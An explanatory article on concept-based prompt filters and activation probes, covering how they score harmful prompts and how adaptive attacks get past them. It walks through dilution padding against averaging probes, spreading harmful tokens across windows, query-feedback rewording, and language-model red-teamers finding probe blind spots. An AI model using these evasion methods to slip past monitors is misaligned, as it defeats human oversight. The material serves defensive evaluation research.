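# Concept-based prompt filters under adaptive attack, and retraining them on upweighted bypass examples

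## How a filter finds a harmful concept in a prompt

A concept-based prompt filter screens requests to a generative AI system, such as a chatbot or an image generator. It converts each prompt into a vector (a list of numbers), uses the vector to score how strongly the prompt expresses a harmful concept, and blocks the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold. The concept may be broad, such as harmfulness, or narrow, such as murder.

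People who want harmful output can reword their prompts until the filter's score drops below the threshold. Such an attack is adaptive if the attacker designs it against a particular defence, using knowledge of the defence or feedback from it. The developer can respond by adding harmful prompts that got through, called bypass examples, to the training set and retraining the filter, often with extra weight on each one. How well the attacks and the retraining work depends on what the filter computes.

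### From prompt to decision

Suppose someone types "a man gets murdered" into an image generator. The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A text encoder, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, turns each token into a vector that also depends on the surrounding tokens. The filter then condenses these vectors into a single vector x, called the prompt's embedding. For instance, it might keep only the last token's vector, or take the largest value at each position across all the tokens' vectors. Prompts with similar meanings tend to have embeddings that are close together, so a filter can catch wordings that nobody anticipated.

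The encoder can be a separate network or part of the protected model. A language model computes such vectors, called activations, at every layer as it produces an answer. A probe is a filter that uses a small classifier trained on the activations of the model it protects. Google DeepMind has developed probes for its Gemini models. Probes add little computation because the protected model computes the activations anyway.

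The simplest filter stores one further vector, w, of the same length as x. This is the concept direction: prompts that express the concept score higher along it than prompts that do not. The score is the dot product

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

and the filter blocks the prompt if w·x is greater than the threshold t. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let w = (0.6, 0.8) and t = 5.3, and let the murder prompt have the embedding (4, 5). Its score is 2.4 + 4.0 = 6.4, so the filter blocks it. A question about how to kill a frozen computer program might have the embedding (3.5, 3) and score 4.5, which lets it through, as it should. A murder scene in roundabout wording might have the embedding (2, 4). It scores 4.4 and gets through too.

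No threshold sorts all three of these prompts correctly, because the harmless question scores higher than the roundabout murder scene. The question is a hard negative, a harmless prompt that resembles a harmful one, and such prompts make it difficult to choose t. Lowering t reduces the false negative rate (the share of harmful prompts that the filter lets through) but raises the false positive rate (the share of harmless prompts that it blocks). Improving both rates at once requires a better w or a better embedding.

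### Two ways to fit the direction

A developer obtains w from labelled examples. The quickest method averages the embeddings of the harmful examples, averages those of the harmless ones, and takes the difference between the two averages, scaled to length one:

w = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

If the harmful average is (5, 6) and the harmless average is (2, 2), the difference is (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8) used above. The two averages score 7.8 and 2.8 along this direction, and a threshold halfway between them is 5.3. Each example counts equally in its class average unless it is given extra weight, which shifts the average and therefore the direction.

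The difference between means does not reflect how spread out each class is. If embeddings vary a lot along some axis for reasons unrelated to harm, a difference along that axis is weak evidence, but it still gets full weight. Linear discriminant analysis corrects for this by multiplying the difference by the inverse of the within-class scatter matrix, which shrinks the components along which each class varies most.

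Logistic regression goes about it differently. It converts the score into a probability of harm,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

and searches for the w and the offset b that minimise the total loss −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] over the training examples, where y is 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones. During the search each example pulls on w in proportion to its error, y − p. A harmful prompt that already has p = 0.99 pulls with a strength of 0.01, and one with p = 0.1 pulls with a strength of 0.9. Prompts near the boundary or on the wrong side of it therefore decide where the direction ends up, whereas typical prompts dominate a difference between means. The final rule has the same form as before: p exceeds one half exactly when w·x exceeds −b, and the operator is free to move that cut-off.

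Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, computed a discriminant direction at every layer of a model and chose the layer whose direction best separated 100 validation prompts. They then trained a logistic regression on that layer's activations, using 250 safe and 250 unsafe examples. They fitted a separate classifier for each domain. A single direction seems to suit some kinds of harm better than others. They reported F1 scores (an average of precision and recall, at most 1) above 0.90 for finance but in the mid-0.70s for social media, and implicit hate speech was about as hard.

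Both methods pick up whatever separates the two training sets, which may not be harm. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) took harmful prompts from the AdvBench collection and harmless ones from Alpaca. Every AdvBench prompt ended in a full stop and almost no Alpaca prompt did. A classifier would have separated the two sets almost perfectly using the final punctuation mark alone, so Llorente-Saguer stripped the punctuation before fitting anything.

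### Comparing a prompt with named concepts

A single direction gives one score for harm as a whole, so a developer who wants to block something new has to gather examples and refit it. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a filter for image generators that avoids this by comparing each prompt with a list of named concepts. Liu and colleagues started with 723 harmful concepts and had a language model write unsafe prompts about each one. The model then wrote a harmless version of each prompt by removing the concept and leaving the rest alone, so "a man gets murdered" was paired with "a man gets kissed". The full dataset had 226,104 prompts. They trained the filter on 578 of the concepts and kept 145 for testing.

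At run time the concept and the prompt both go through the text encoder of the image generator, which stays as it is. A small trainable layer on top compares them by cross-attention, a mechanism that weights the tokens of one text by their relevance to another. The layer computes a query matrix Q from the concept, and a key matrix K and a value matrix V from the tokens of the prompt. The weights are

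A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

where d is the length of each query and key vector, and softmax turns the raw products into positive weights that sum to one. The layer multiplies V by these weights. For the concept "murder", the token "murdered" should receive most of the weight and "man" very little. The same prompt consequently has a different embedding for every concept on the list.

The layer learns through a contrastive loss, which falls as matching items move together and mismatched items move apart. Each concept is matched with the unsafe prompt written around it, and mismatched with that prompt's harmless twin and all the prompts in the training batch that belong to other concepts. When Liu and colleagues trained without the harmless twins, the filter's ability to rank unsafe prompts above safe ones fell from 0.914 to 0.607 on prompts with synonyms, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

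Latent Guard computes the cosine similarity, a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), between each concept's embedding and the matching prompt embedding. This measure depends on the angle between the two vectors, not their lengths. Latent Guard blocks the prompt if any concept's similarity exceeds the threshold. The filter uses the concept list only at this last step, so an operator can add or delete a concept without retraining. Checking one prompt against 578 concepts took about a millisecond.

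Liu and colleagues tested three kinds of unsafe prompt: explicit ones that name the concept, ones that use a synonym, and adversarial ones in which an optimised string replaces the concept. They mixed each kind with an equal number of safe prompts, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

| Test prompts | Keyword list | Language-model classifier | Latent Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, training concepts | 0.805 | 0.747 | 0.868 |
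| Synonym, training concepts | 0.549 | 0.764 | 0.828 |
| Adversarial, training concepts | 0.587 | 0.867 | 0.829 |
| Explicit, new concepts | 0.895 | 0.746 | 0.867 |
| Synonym, new concepts | 0.482 | 0.757 | 0.824 |
| Adversarial, new concepts | 0.494 | 0.862 | 0.819 |

A keyword list blocks any prompt that contains a forbidden string. It works well when people use the forbidden word, even beating Latent Guard on explicit prompts with new concepts, but it does no better than guessing when they use a different word. Latent Guard loses only about four points after the same change. Its small loss on adversarial prompts is less impressive than it seems, because Liu and colleagues optimised those prompts so that the text encoder would map each one to the same point as the original, and Latent Guard takes its input from that encoder. The altered wording can hide the concept from a person or a keyword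 list while leaving Latent Guard's input largely unchanged. The test did not include attempts to move a prompt away from the concept as Latent Guard measures it.

The editable list also has a drawback, because the filter's accuracy depends on which concepts are on it. On Unsafe Diffusion, an outside collection of prompts, accuracy was 0.794 with all 578 concepts and 0.600 with a random half of them. These results are all from 2024, on the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and are now of historical interest. The classifier in the table was a general-purpose chat model with seven billion parameters that Liu and colleagues only prompted to classify the inputs. Classifiers trained for the task do much better, as a 2026 comparison further on shows.

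*Efficient Detection of Toxic Prompts in Large Language Models* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to chatbots in another filter, ToxicDetector. A language model condenses each known toxic prompt into a one-sentence description of its aim, then generates variations on those descriptions. For every incoming prompt, the filter takes the protected model's activations at the last token, computes their dot products with the activations of all the descriptions, and keeps the largest product at each layer. A small neural network uses these maxima to classify the prompt. The reported accuracy on one public collection was 96.39%, with a false positive rate of 2.00%, on Llama and Gemma models of that period.

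*JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) uses two concepts, toxic and jailbreak. A jailbreak is a prompt that wraps a harmful request in text meant to make a model comply, such as a role-playing frame. The toxic concept is the main direction in which activations of harmful prompts differ from those of harmless prompts, and the jailbreak concept is the main direction in which activations of jailbreaks differ from those of plain harmful requests. To test a new prompt, JBShield subtracts the average harmless activation from the prompt's activation and takes the cosine similarity of the result with the toxic direction. It does the same with the average harmful activation and the jailbreak direction. The filter flags a prompt only if each similarity exceeds its own threshold. A plain harmful request may therefore pass, on the assumption that the model will refuse it without the filter's help.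 Calibrated on 30 prompts of each kind, including examples of the attack being tested, JBShield had an average accuracy of 0.95 over nine attacks and five open models. When the calibration and test attacks differed, the results were sometimes much worse, with F1 falling below 0.2 for one attack, Puzzler.

Zhang and colleagues also attacked their own defence, using full access to the models and including both concepts in the attack's objective. They generated 50 prompts per model with each of three attack methods. Success rates averaged 4.0% for a gradient-based method and 0.4% for a fuzzing method. For a genetic-algorithm method, they also report 0.4% in the text, but their per-model results average 3.6%, with 18% on one model.

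### Why average accuracy misleads

Whether a filter with an accuracy of 0.95 is ready for use depends on how rare harmful prompts are and on how many harmless users the operator is willing to block. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, a filter that never blocks anything is 99.9% accurate.

Many studies instead report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of harmful prompts caught against the share of harmless prompts blocked at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. The AUROC does not depend on how rare harmful prompts are. It also does not depend on any one threshold, which is both useful and limiting, because an operator has to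 choose a single threshold.

Llorente-Saguer fitted a harmfulness direction in each of twelve small language models, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The models came from four families and had 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. The best fitting method started with the difference between the class means, then rotated the direction to maximise a smoothed count of the harmful–harmless pairs that it ranked correctly. Its AUROC averaged 0.982, and it caught 79.7% of harmful prompts at a threshold that blocked 1% of harmless ones. The plain difference between means had nearly the same AUROC, 0.975, but caught only 70.6% of harmful prompts at the same 1% rate.

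In a million prompts of which a thousand are harmful, the better of these two directions blocks 797 of the harmful prompts and 9,990 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten of the prompts it blocks are harmless. Its accuracy is just under 99%, compared with 99.9% for a filter that blocks nothing. An operator who wants to block fewer harmless prompts has to raise the threshold, which also reduces the share of harmful prompts caught.

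The 79.7% is an average over easier and harder prompts. With Alpaca as the harmless set, the direction caught 86.7% of the test prompts from AdvBench, which had also supplied the training examples. It caught 59.6% of the prompts from HarmBench and 65.0% of those from JailbreakBench, two harmful collections that were not used in the fit. The estimates are also rough, because the test set held 750 harmless prompts. A 1% false positive rate amounts to seven or eight of them, so a few unusual prompts can move the threshold a long way. For one model, the 95% interval around the catch rate ran from 45.5% to 84.0%.

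Changing the model can make a probe catch far fewer harmful prompts even when its AUROC falls only slightly. In the Gemma-3 family, Llorente-Saguer took the direction from the base model and applied it to the version trained to follow instructions. The AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.922, while the share of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false positive rate fell from 75.1% to 17.5%. A direction fitted on the new model worked well again, so the information was still there, but along a different axis. Developers should therefore refit the probe when they update the protected model.

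The direction a filter uses also depends on how token vectors are condensed into one embedding. In the four instruction-tuned models, Llorente-Saguer compared a direction fitted on the last token with one fitted on the largest value across all tokens, at the same layer, and found them about 73° apart, close to a right angle. Both separated harmful from harmless prompts well. A model therefore appears to have several usable harmfulness directions, and the designer's choices determine which one a filter uses. Llorente-Saguer tested all of this on cleanly worded English prompts, with no attacker.

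### Classifiers and refusals

A language-model classifier is a second language model that developers have trained to judge prompts and that generates or scores a verdict such as "unsafe". It needs a complete pass through its own network for every prompt. Llorente-Saguer ran three public ones on the same test set as the fitted directions:

| Filter | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught at a 1% false positive rate |
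|---|---|---|
| Difference between class means | 0.975 | 70.6% |
| Optimised direction | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion parameters | 0.939 | 30.4% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.994 | 93.2% |
| WildGuard, 7 billion parameters | 0.998 | 99.6% |

The two best classifiers clearly beat the linear directions, and they pay for it in time: 50 milliseconds per prompt for WildGuard and 74 for Llama Guard 3, against about 4 for a probe that shares the protected model's own computation. Size guarantees nothing, though. ShieldGemma, the largest of the three, had particular trouble with hard negatives. With those as the harmless set, it caught between 14.5% and 30.5% of harmful prompts, depending on the collection. (The study also tested a probe called Latent Guard, which has nothing to do with the image filter of that name.)

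The protected model's own refusals are another separate safeguard. They are part of the model's replies and are learned in training, so an operator cannot adjust them by setting a threshold or swapping out a list of concepts. A filter's decision does not depend on whether the model would have refused. Llorente-Saguer tested this on "abliterated" models, which are open models from whose weights hobbyists have removed the direction that produces refusals. The harmfulness direction worked almost as well in these versions as in the originals, with the AUROC of the optimised fit changing by at most 0.007 across the four families. Zhang and colleagues found that in the jailbreaks they examined, the toxic concept was generally still present in the activations when the model complied. A prompt that gets past a model's refusals may therefore still score above the threshold of a filter on that model.

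## What makes an attack adaptive

An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the defence or feedback from it. Latent Guard's adversarial prompts were not adaptive, because they targeted the text encoder and not the filter. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a paper on defences for image classifiers, adds that the attacker starts after the designer has fully specified the defence, and gets another turn if the designer then changes it. A retrained filter therefore needs to be tested against a new attack, because the old one targeted the filter as it was before retraining.

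A fixed test set is a collection of attack prompts assembled beforehand, often from attacks on other systems. It measures how well a filter recognises known attacks. In a transfer attack, the attacker develops prompts against a substitute system and then sends them to the real target. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with a direct attack, in which the attacker develops the prompts on the target itself.

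A defence can look much stronger against a fixed set of attacks than against an attacker who adapts. *AttriGuard* (2026) tests PIGuard, a defence against prompt injection (instructions that an outsider plants in material an AI agent reads). Attacks from a fixed set succeeded 4.92% of the time, while attackers who could revise their text, making up to 200 full attempts per case, succeeded 52.46% of the time. The median number of attempts was 4.5.

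Feedback from a filter can help an attacker more than knowledge of its design. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) describes attacks on a probe that reads the beginning of a model's answer. On a Llama model, the probe caught every attack from two strategies that tried to keep the material it detects out of the beginning. It caught only 65% when the attacker generated 21 candidates and kept the one with the lowest probe score.

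*Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) defines an attack on a monitor as adaptive only if the attacker queries some version of that monitor and uses its scores or decisions to build or select prompts. By this definition, rewording a request until the model stops refusing is not an adaptive attack on the monitor, because the attacker is adapting only to the model's refusals.

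### The case against fixed tests

The demand for adaptive testing comes from research on image classifiers, which attackers can fool with small changes to the pixels. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) noted that other researchers quickly broke most of the defences proposed in that field, and blamed much of this on poor testing. Existing attacks are tuned to existing defences, so an attack that fails against a new defence may only need adjusting. Carlini and colleagues asked designers to state a threat model (the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities) and then try as hard as they could to defeat their own defence within it. They considered tests with non-adaptive attacks to be of "very limited utility".

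Designers took up the advice, but their tests were often still too weak. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences tested with an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen defences from leading conferences and got around every one. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The attacks that worked were simpler than those the designers had tried, but no single attack would have beaten all thirteen.

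*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) found the same weakness in defences for language models. Its attacks bypassed 12 defences, with success rates above 90% for most, although the original evaluations of the majority had reported rates near zero.

This record is a reason for caution about JBShield. Zhang and colleagues attacked their own filter adaptively, and on average few of their attempts succeeded. But that success rate depends on the quality of the attack as well as the filter, and an outsider with a fresh idea may do better.

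### What the attacker can see

Attackers differ in what they learn from each prompt. The two-number filter from the previous section has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the threshold 5.3. An attacker might reword the murder prompt so that its score falls from 6.4 to 5.9.

An attacker who has the filter's weights, known as white-box access, can compute the gradient, which gives the change to the prompt's embedding that lowers the score fastest. An attacker who sees only the scores can still tell when a rewording helps and build on it. An attacker who sees only whether the filter blocked the prompt learns much less, because they can't tell whether a rewording that is still blocked lowered the score. The last kind of attacker gets no response from the filter.

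An attacker who gets no response from a filter can still adapt to it if the filter is public. Aremu and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot query the deployed monitor but knows how it works and can build a copy. If the monitor is a fixed public program, the copy is exact, and any attack that gets past the copy will also get past the original. They tested two public guard models and a probe, all of which judged a model's responses, with thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless material. Attacks developed on copies evaded each one at least 79% of the time. They then fine-tuned the protected model so that its activations lined up with a secret random direction whenever it produced harmful output. Attackers who had to guess the direction succeeded less than half as often.

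That result depends on the monitor working silently. A prompt filter that blocks requests reveals its decision each time, so its designer should assume that an attacker can at least see whether a prompt was blocked. The attacker may have trouble telling a block from an ordinary refusal by the model, unless the filter returns a distinctive error message.

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, defenders should assume that the general method is public. Carlini and colleagues accept that a defence may still rely on a small secret, as encryption does, if its owner can easily replace the secret and attackers cannot extract it through queries. A fixed concept direction does not meet the second condition well, because every answer from the filter reveals something about where the boundary lies.

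### Units of cost

Queries are the easiest measure of an attacker's effort to count, but attacks that use the same number of queries can take very different amounts of work. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared eight attacks on three small open models. Two of them collected one response per request, so a count of responses would rate them as equal. One of the two placed each request in a ready-made fictional frame, while the other first ran a search of 250 steps with 512 candidates at each step, or 128,000 candidates in all.

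The search takes computing time, which costs money. Human attackers also spend hours of skilled work, which matter most in the red-team trials described later. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. An operator may care more about how much time and money an attack takes. A filter that takes a week to beat could still deter someone who wants a quick answer, though it would not stop a well-funded group.

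A jailbreak can also lower the quality of the answer, because a model that has to decode a cipher or keep up an elaborate role can do worse at the task itself. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) reported widespread losses of this kind. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss for 28 jailbreaks on five science benchmarks. Across all the models tested, the loss was 21.8% on the benchmark that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that required the least. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its normal performance on average, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. Developers therefore cannot count on this loss to protect their most capable models.

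### Passing the filter is half of success

An attack succeeds only if the prompt passes the filter and the attacker still gets what they wanted. A question about gardening will pass a murder filter, but it won't get the attacker any help with murder. Carlini and colleagues made the same point about malware, where a disguised program has to evade the detector and still do its damage.

The probability of success is therefore a product:

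P(success) = P(harmful result) × P(unflagged, given a harmful result)

An attack succeeds when a reworded prompt still produces a harmful answer and the filter misses it. If 40% of an attacker's rewordings produce a harmful answer and the filter misses half of those, the success rate is 20%. Studies differ in which of these rates they report. Aremu and colleagues report how often the filter misses, so their 79% is a share of harmful responses, not of all attempts. In the 21-candidate search on the Llama probe, 35% of the variants got past the probe but only 30% succeeded, presumably because the other 5% were no longer harmful.

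The false positive rate has to appear next to the attack success rate, since a filter that blocks everything defeats every attack. In one further test, the Llama probe blocked all the attacks that put a harmless preamble before the harmful part of the answer, but it also blocked all the harmless answers used for comparison.

A person or, more often, a program must decide whether a result is harmful. Nguyen and colleagues scored the same attacks with different judges. One judge looked for stock refusal phrases and counted any response without them as a success. Another was a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answer was. Attacks that translated requests into languages with little training data succeeded 96.0% of the time under the first judge and 2.7% under the second. Of the 50 final responses the researchers reviewed from one model, 31 merely translated the request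 back into English.

Even a fairly accurate judge can distort a low rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result as

measured rate = h·a + f·(1 − a)

where a is the true success rate, h is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f is the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. Suppose that a strong filter holds attackers to a true rate of 5%, and that the judge has h = 0.9 and f = 0.1. The measured rate is 0.045 + 0.095 = 14%, and most of the apparent successes are the judge's mistakes.

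The requests used in a test can also be mislabeled as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one widely used collection of "harmful" prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. If a filter lets such a prompt through, the test counts an error even though the filter was right to allow it.

### One attempt, many attempts, many requests

Most studies count a request as a success if any of several attempts at it works. If every attempt has the same probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

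1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 0.01 probability of bypassing the filter, the chance of at least one bypass is 1% for one attempt, about 60% for 90 and about 98% for 392, even though the attack has not improved.

Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2, a model from 2023, without any disguise. The language-model judge found no successes when each request got one response. When each got 100 responses, it found at least one success for half of the requests, and a rough manual check put the figure at 42%. The number of attempts can even reverse a ranking. On another old model, Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrote the request beat the fictional frame by 64% to 32% under the original budgets. After Nguyen and colleagues allowed each attack at most five responses, the fictional frame won by 66% to 16%. (They also cut the rewriting attack from five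 parallel searches to one, so the response limit may not explain the whole change.)

When the target includes a filter, k in the formula has to count different wordings, not repeated tries of the same prompt. A chatbot's answers vary from one try to the next, but a typical filter gives the same prompt the same score every time, so resending a blocked prompt achieves nothing. Different wordings are not independent tries either, because a filter that blocks one may well block similar ones.

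Requests also differ in difficulty. Suppose that half of them have p = 0.02 and the other half can never succeed. The average is still 0.01, but after 90 attempts only 42% of the requests have succeeded, compared with 60% if every request had p = 0.01, and the rate can never exceed 50%. The average at k = 1 therefore cannot predict the success rate of an attacker who makes many attempts, so an evaluation needs a curve showing the success rate at each budget.

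A universal attack is one method that works on many different requests. Its success rate can be far below that of an attacker who picks the best method for each request. If one template works on four requests out of ten and a second works on three others, the better template has a success rate of 40%, while an attacker who tries both reaches 70%. A universal attack takes less work per request, though, because the attacker can find it once and then reuse it on new requests or share it with others.

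### Language models against a high-stakes probe

*Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (Blandfort and Graham, 2025) showed how much an attacker can achieve with ordinary access to a language model and some feedback. The target was a probe of the kind introduced in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025). The probe flags conversations that could lead to significant harm or large benefits. These conversations need not be malicious, but the probe works much like a filter for harmful prompts because it turns the activations of the protected model, Llama-3.3-70B, into a score between 0 and 1. Blandfort and Graham trained their own copy and used a threshold of 0.5. Their probe had an average AUROC of 0.91 on data from sources outside its training set.

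The attacker was another language model, used without any training or fine-tuning. It received a short description of the probe but not its weights or gradients. Each run consisted of 100 conversations, split into 20 rounds of five. In each round, the attacker wrote the conversations, including the assistant's side, and the probe classified them. A version of GPT-5 judged whether each conversation really was high-stakes. The attacker then received feedback on which attempts had worked, with brief reasons, and the whole history stayed in its context for the next round.

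In one task, the attacker looked for false negatives, which are conversations that the judge labeled high-stakes but the probe did not. In the other, it looked for false positives. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, not the probe's error rates on ordinary traffic.

| Attacker | False negatives, first batch | False negatives, second half | False positives, first batch | False positives, second half |
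|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.0% | 63.6% | 20.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% | 11.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.0% | 22.5% | 0.0% | 21.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 7.3% |

GPT-5 had few successes at first but improved quickly with feedback. The first-batch figures are rough because five runs yield only 25 opening conversations, so 8.0% is two conversations. Even so, a test that stopped after the first batch would have made the probe look far safer than it was.

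The weaker attackers improved less, and the larger ones among them did not always do better. GPT-OSS-120B has more than four times as many parameters as Gemma-3-27B but found far fewer false negatives. About a third of its output was in the wrong format, although Blandfort and Graham excluded those batches from the percentages. Models other than GPT-5 tended to settle on a strategy in the first few rounds and stay with it. A test with a weak attacker can therefore miss most of what a strong one would find.

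In the successful conversations, the probe tended to miss serious matters described in a flat, administrative tone and to flag harmless ones full of alarming vocabulary, such as a briefing on a financial crisis that the user had clearly labelled as a class exercise. It seems to have relied partly on wording and tone, which usually match the stakes but which an attacker can change without changing the stakes.

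Blandfort and Graham also required some conversations to fit a particular setting, such as medicine or finance. They were paying for the project themselves, so they ran these tests on a second probe, built on the smaller Qwen3-8B model. With the restriction, GPT-5's success rate fell from about 85% to 76% for false negatives and from about 68% to 32% for false positives. Requiring a realistic setting evidently made false positives much harder to produce but gave little protection against false negatives. One false positive that GPT-5 still produced involved a 99-cent purchase with a threatening licence agreement.

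The exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern. In one run, 78% of Gemma-3-27B's attempts at false negatives succeeded, and in two others none did. The results for individual settings come from single runs. For GPT-5's false negatives in medicine, the paper reports 46% in one table and 80% in another.

The judge also makes mistakes. It rated a user's trouble changing the mailing address on an investment account as high-stakes, which Blandfort and Graham thought was wrong. If the probe lets such a conversation pass, the attack counts as a success, though a human reviewer might not count it. The attacker also received the judge's verdicts, so it could have learned to exploit the judge's mistakes as well as the probe's. Blandfort and Graham checked only a few cases by hand.

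They also kept the threshold at 0.5 instead of setting it to a chosen false positive rate on ordinary traffic, so the results do not show how the probe would compare with another filter that blocks the same share of harmless conversations. They attacked probes for only one concept. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) has since used a similar set-up with three concepts, including harmful replies, but to produce training data for the probes, not to compare how easily attackers could beat them.

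## How far a prompt must move to pass a linear filter

A linear filter blocks a prompt with embedding x when w·x is greater than t. The boundary between blocked and allowed embeddings is therefore a hyperplane, which is a straight line when embeddings have two entries. To pass the filter, an attacker has to move a blocked embedding at least the distance to the nearest point on that hyperplane.

### The shortest move

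Suppose that a change to the prompt moves its embedding from x to x + δ. The new prompt passes if w·(x + δ) ≤ t, so the move has to lower the score by at least w·x − t:

−w·δ ≥ w·x − t

The size of a dot product never exceeds the product of the two vectors' lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so −w·δ is at most ‖w‖‖δ‖. Combining the two gives

‖δ‖ ≥ (w·x − t) / ‖w‖

The right-hand side is the distance from x to the boundary. A move of that length is enough if it points in the direction opposite to w.

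In the two-number example, w = (0.6, 0.8) has length 1, the murder prompt at (4, 5) scores 6.4, and the threshold is 5.3, so the distance to the boundary is 6.4 − 5.3 = 1.1. Moving the embedding that far in the direction directly opposite to w takes it to (3.34, 4.12), which scores 5.3 and passes. Dividing by ‖w‖ matters for methods such as logistic regression, where w can have any length. Doubling both w and t doubles the gap between score and threshold but doesn't move the boundary, so every distance to it stays the same.

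Only movement along w lowers the score. The roundabout murder scene at (2, 4) is 2.24 away from the original prompt, about twice the minimum. Most of the extra distance comes from overshooting the boundary, since the scene scores only 4.4, and a little comes from moving sideways. In a realistic embedding, sideways movement can add far more distance. In 4,096 dimensions, a move in a random direction typically has only 1/64 of its length along w, so it would have to be about 70 long to lower the score as much as a move of 1.1 directly toward the boundary. Rewordings don't move embeddings at random, but the comparison gives some idea of how much an attacker gains from knowing w or getting feedback on the score.

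The distance is only a lower bound because the attacker can't choose δ directly. They edit text, which the encoder turns into a vector, and many vectors are not the embedding of any text. There may be no prompt at (3.34, 4.12), and the nearest real prompt on the allowed side may be much further away or no longer about murder.

The distance a prompt must move also doesn't measure the effort an attacker needs, because changing one word can move an embedding further than carefully rewriting a whole paragraph. Converting a distance of 1.1 into words, hours or queries requires knowing how the encoder responds to edits, which the formula doesn't include. A developer who measures large distances for known harmful prompts therefore can't conclude that the filter is hard to beat.

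### Diluting an average

Averaging makes one such move possible. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe a standard linear probe that scores every token separately and takes the mean:

score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·x_n) / n

Suppose a prompt has n_h harmful tokens that each score s_h, above the threshold, and n_b neutral tokens that each score s_b, below it. The mean is below t when

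n_h s_h + n_b s_b < t (n_h + n_b)

and rearranging this gives

n_b > n_h (s_h − t) / (t − s_b)

Each harmful token contributes a surplus of s_h − t, and each neutral token cancels t − s_b of it. With 20 harmful tokens, s_h = 3, s_b = 0 and t = 1, it takes 20 × 2 / 1 = 40 neutral tokens to bring the mean down to exactly 1. Adding 41 neutral tokens, which is a few sentences of ordinary text, therefore brings the mean below the threshold without changing the harmful part of the prompt.

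The operator can make dilution harder by lowering the threshold. At t = 0.5 the attacker needs more than 100 neutral tokens, but the filter also blocks more harmless prompts. If the attacker pads with tokens that score −1 instead of 0, only 20 are needed at the original threshold. These figures treat each token's score as fixed, but a real encoder adjusts a token's vector to its context, so padding may also raise or lower the scores of the harmful tokens. The weakness still occurs in practice, as an averaging probe on Gemini missed 99.13% of long-context attacks.

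### Taking the maximum over short windows

One remedy is to average over short stretches of the prompt and keep the highest result. Kramár and colleagues use windows of ten tokens. If the 20 harmful tokens in the example are next to each other, at least one window contains only harmful tokens and has a mean of 3. Adding neutral tokens elsewhere in the prompt can't lower the maximum, however many are added, as long as the scores of the existing tokens stay fixed.

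An attacker can still spread out the harmful tokens. Four of them in one ten-token window would give a mean of 1.2, so the prompt passes only if no ten consecutive tokens include more than three harmful ones. Spreading them out requires breaking up the request itself, which is much more likely to spoil it than adding a few sentences at one end.

A longer window is less sensitive to a single stray token, but it makes high scores easier to dilute. One stray token with a score of 3 adds only 0.3 to the mean of a ten-token window. Kramár and colleagues also test an older design that keeps the peak of a moving average, in which the current token counts for half and all earlier tokens together count for the other half. In that design, the same stray token raises the average from 0 to 1.5, which is enough to trigger the filter by itself.

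Long harmless prompts are the harder problem, because each additional window is another chance of a false alarm. If a single harmless window exceeds the threshold with probability q, the chance of at least one false alarm in m independent windows is 1 − (1 − q)^m, as with repeated attack attempts.

For q = 0.001, a prompt of 100 tokens has ten separate windows and a 1% chance of being blocked, while a 10,000-token document has a thousand windows and a 63% chance. Real windows overlap and tend to resemble their neighbours, so the true chance will differ, but it still rises with length. To bring the long document back down to 1%, the operator would have to raise the threshold until q was about 0.00001, which would let some short harmful prompts through. With a plain average, the chance of blocking a harmless document falls with length, because the accidental high scores mostly cancel out.

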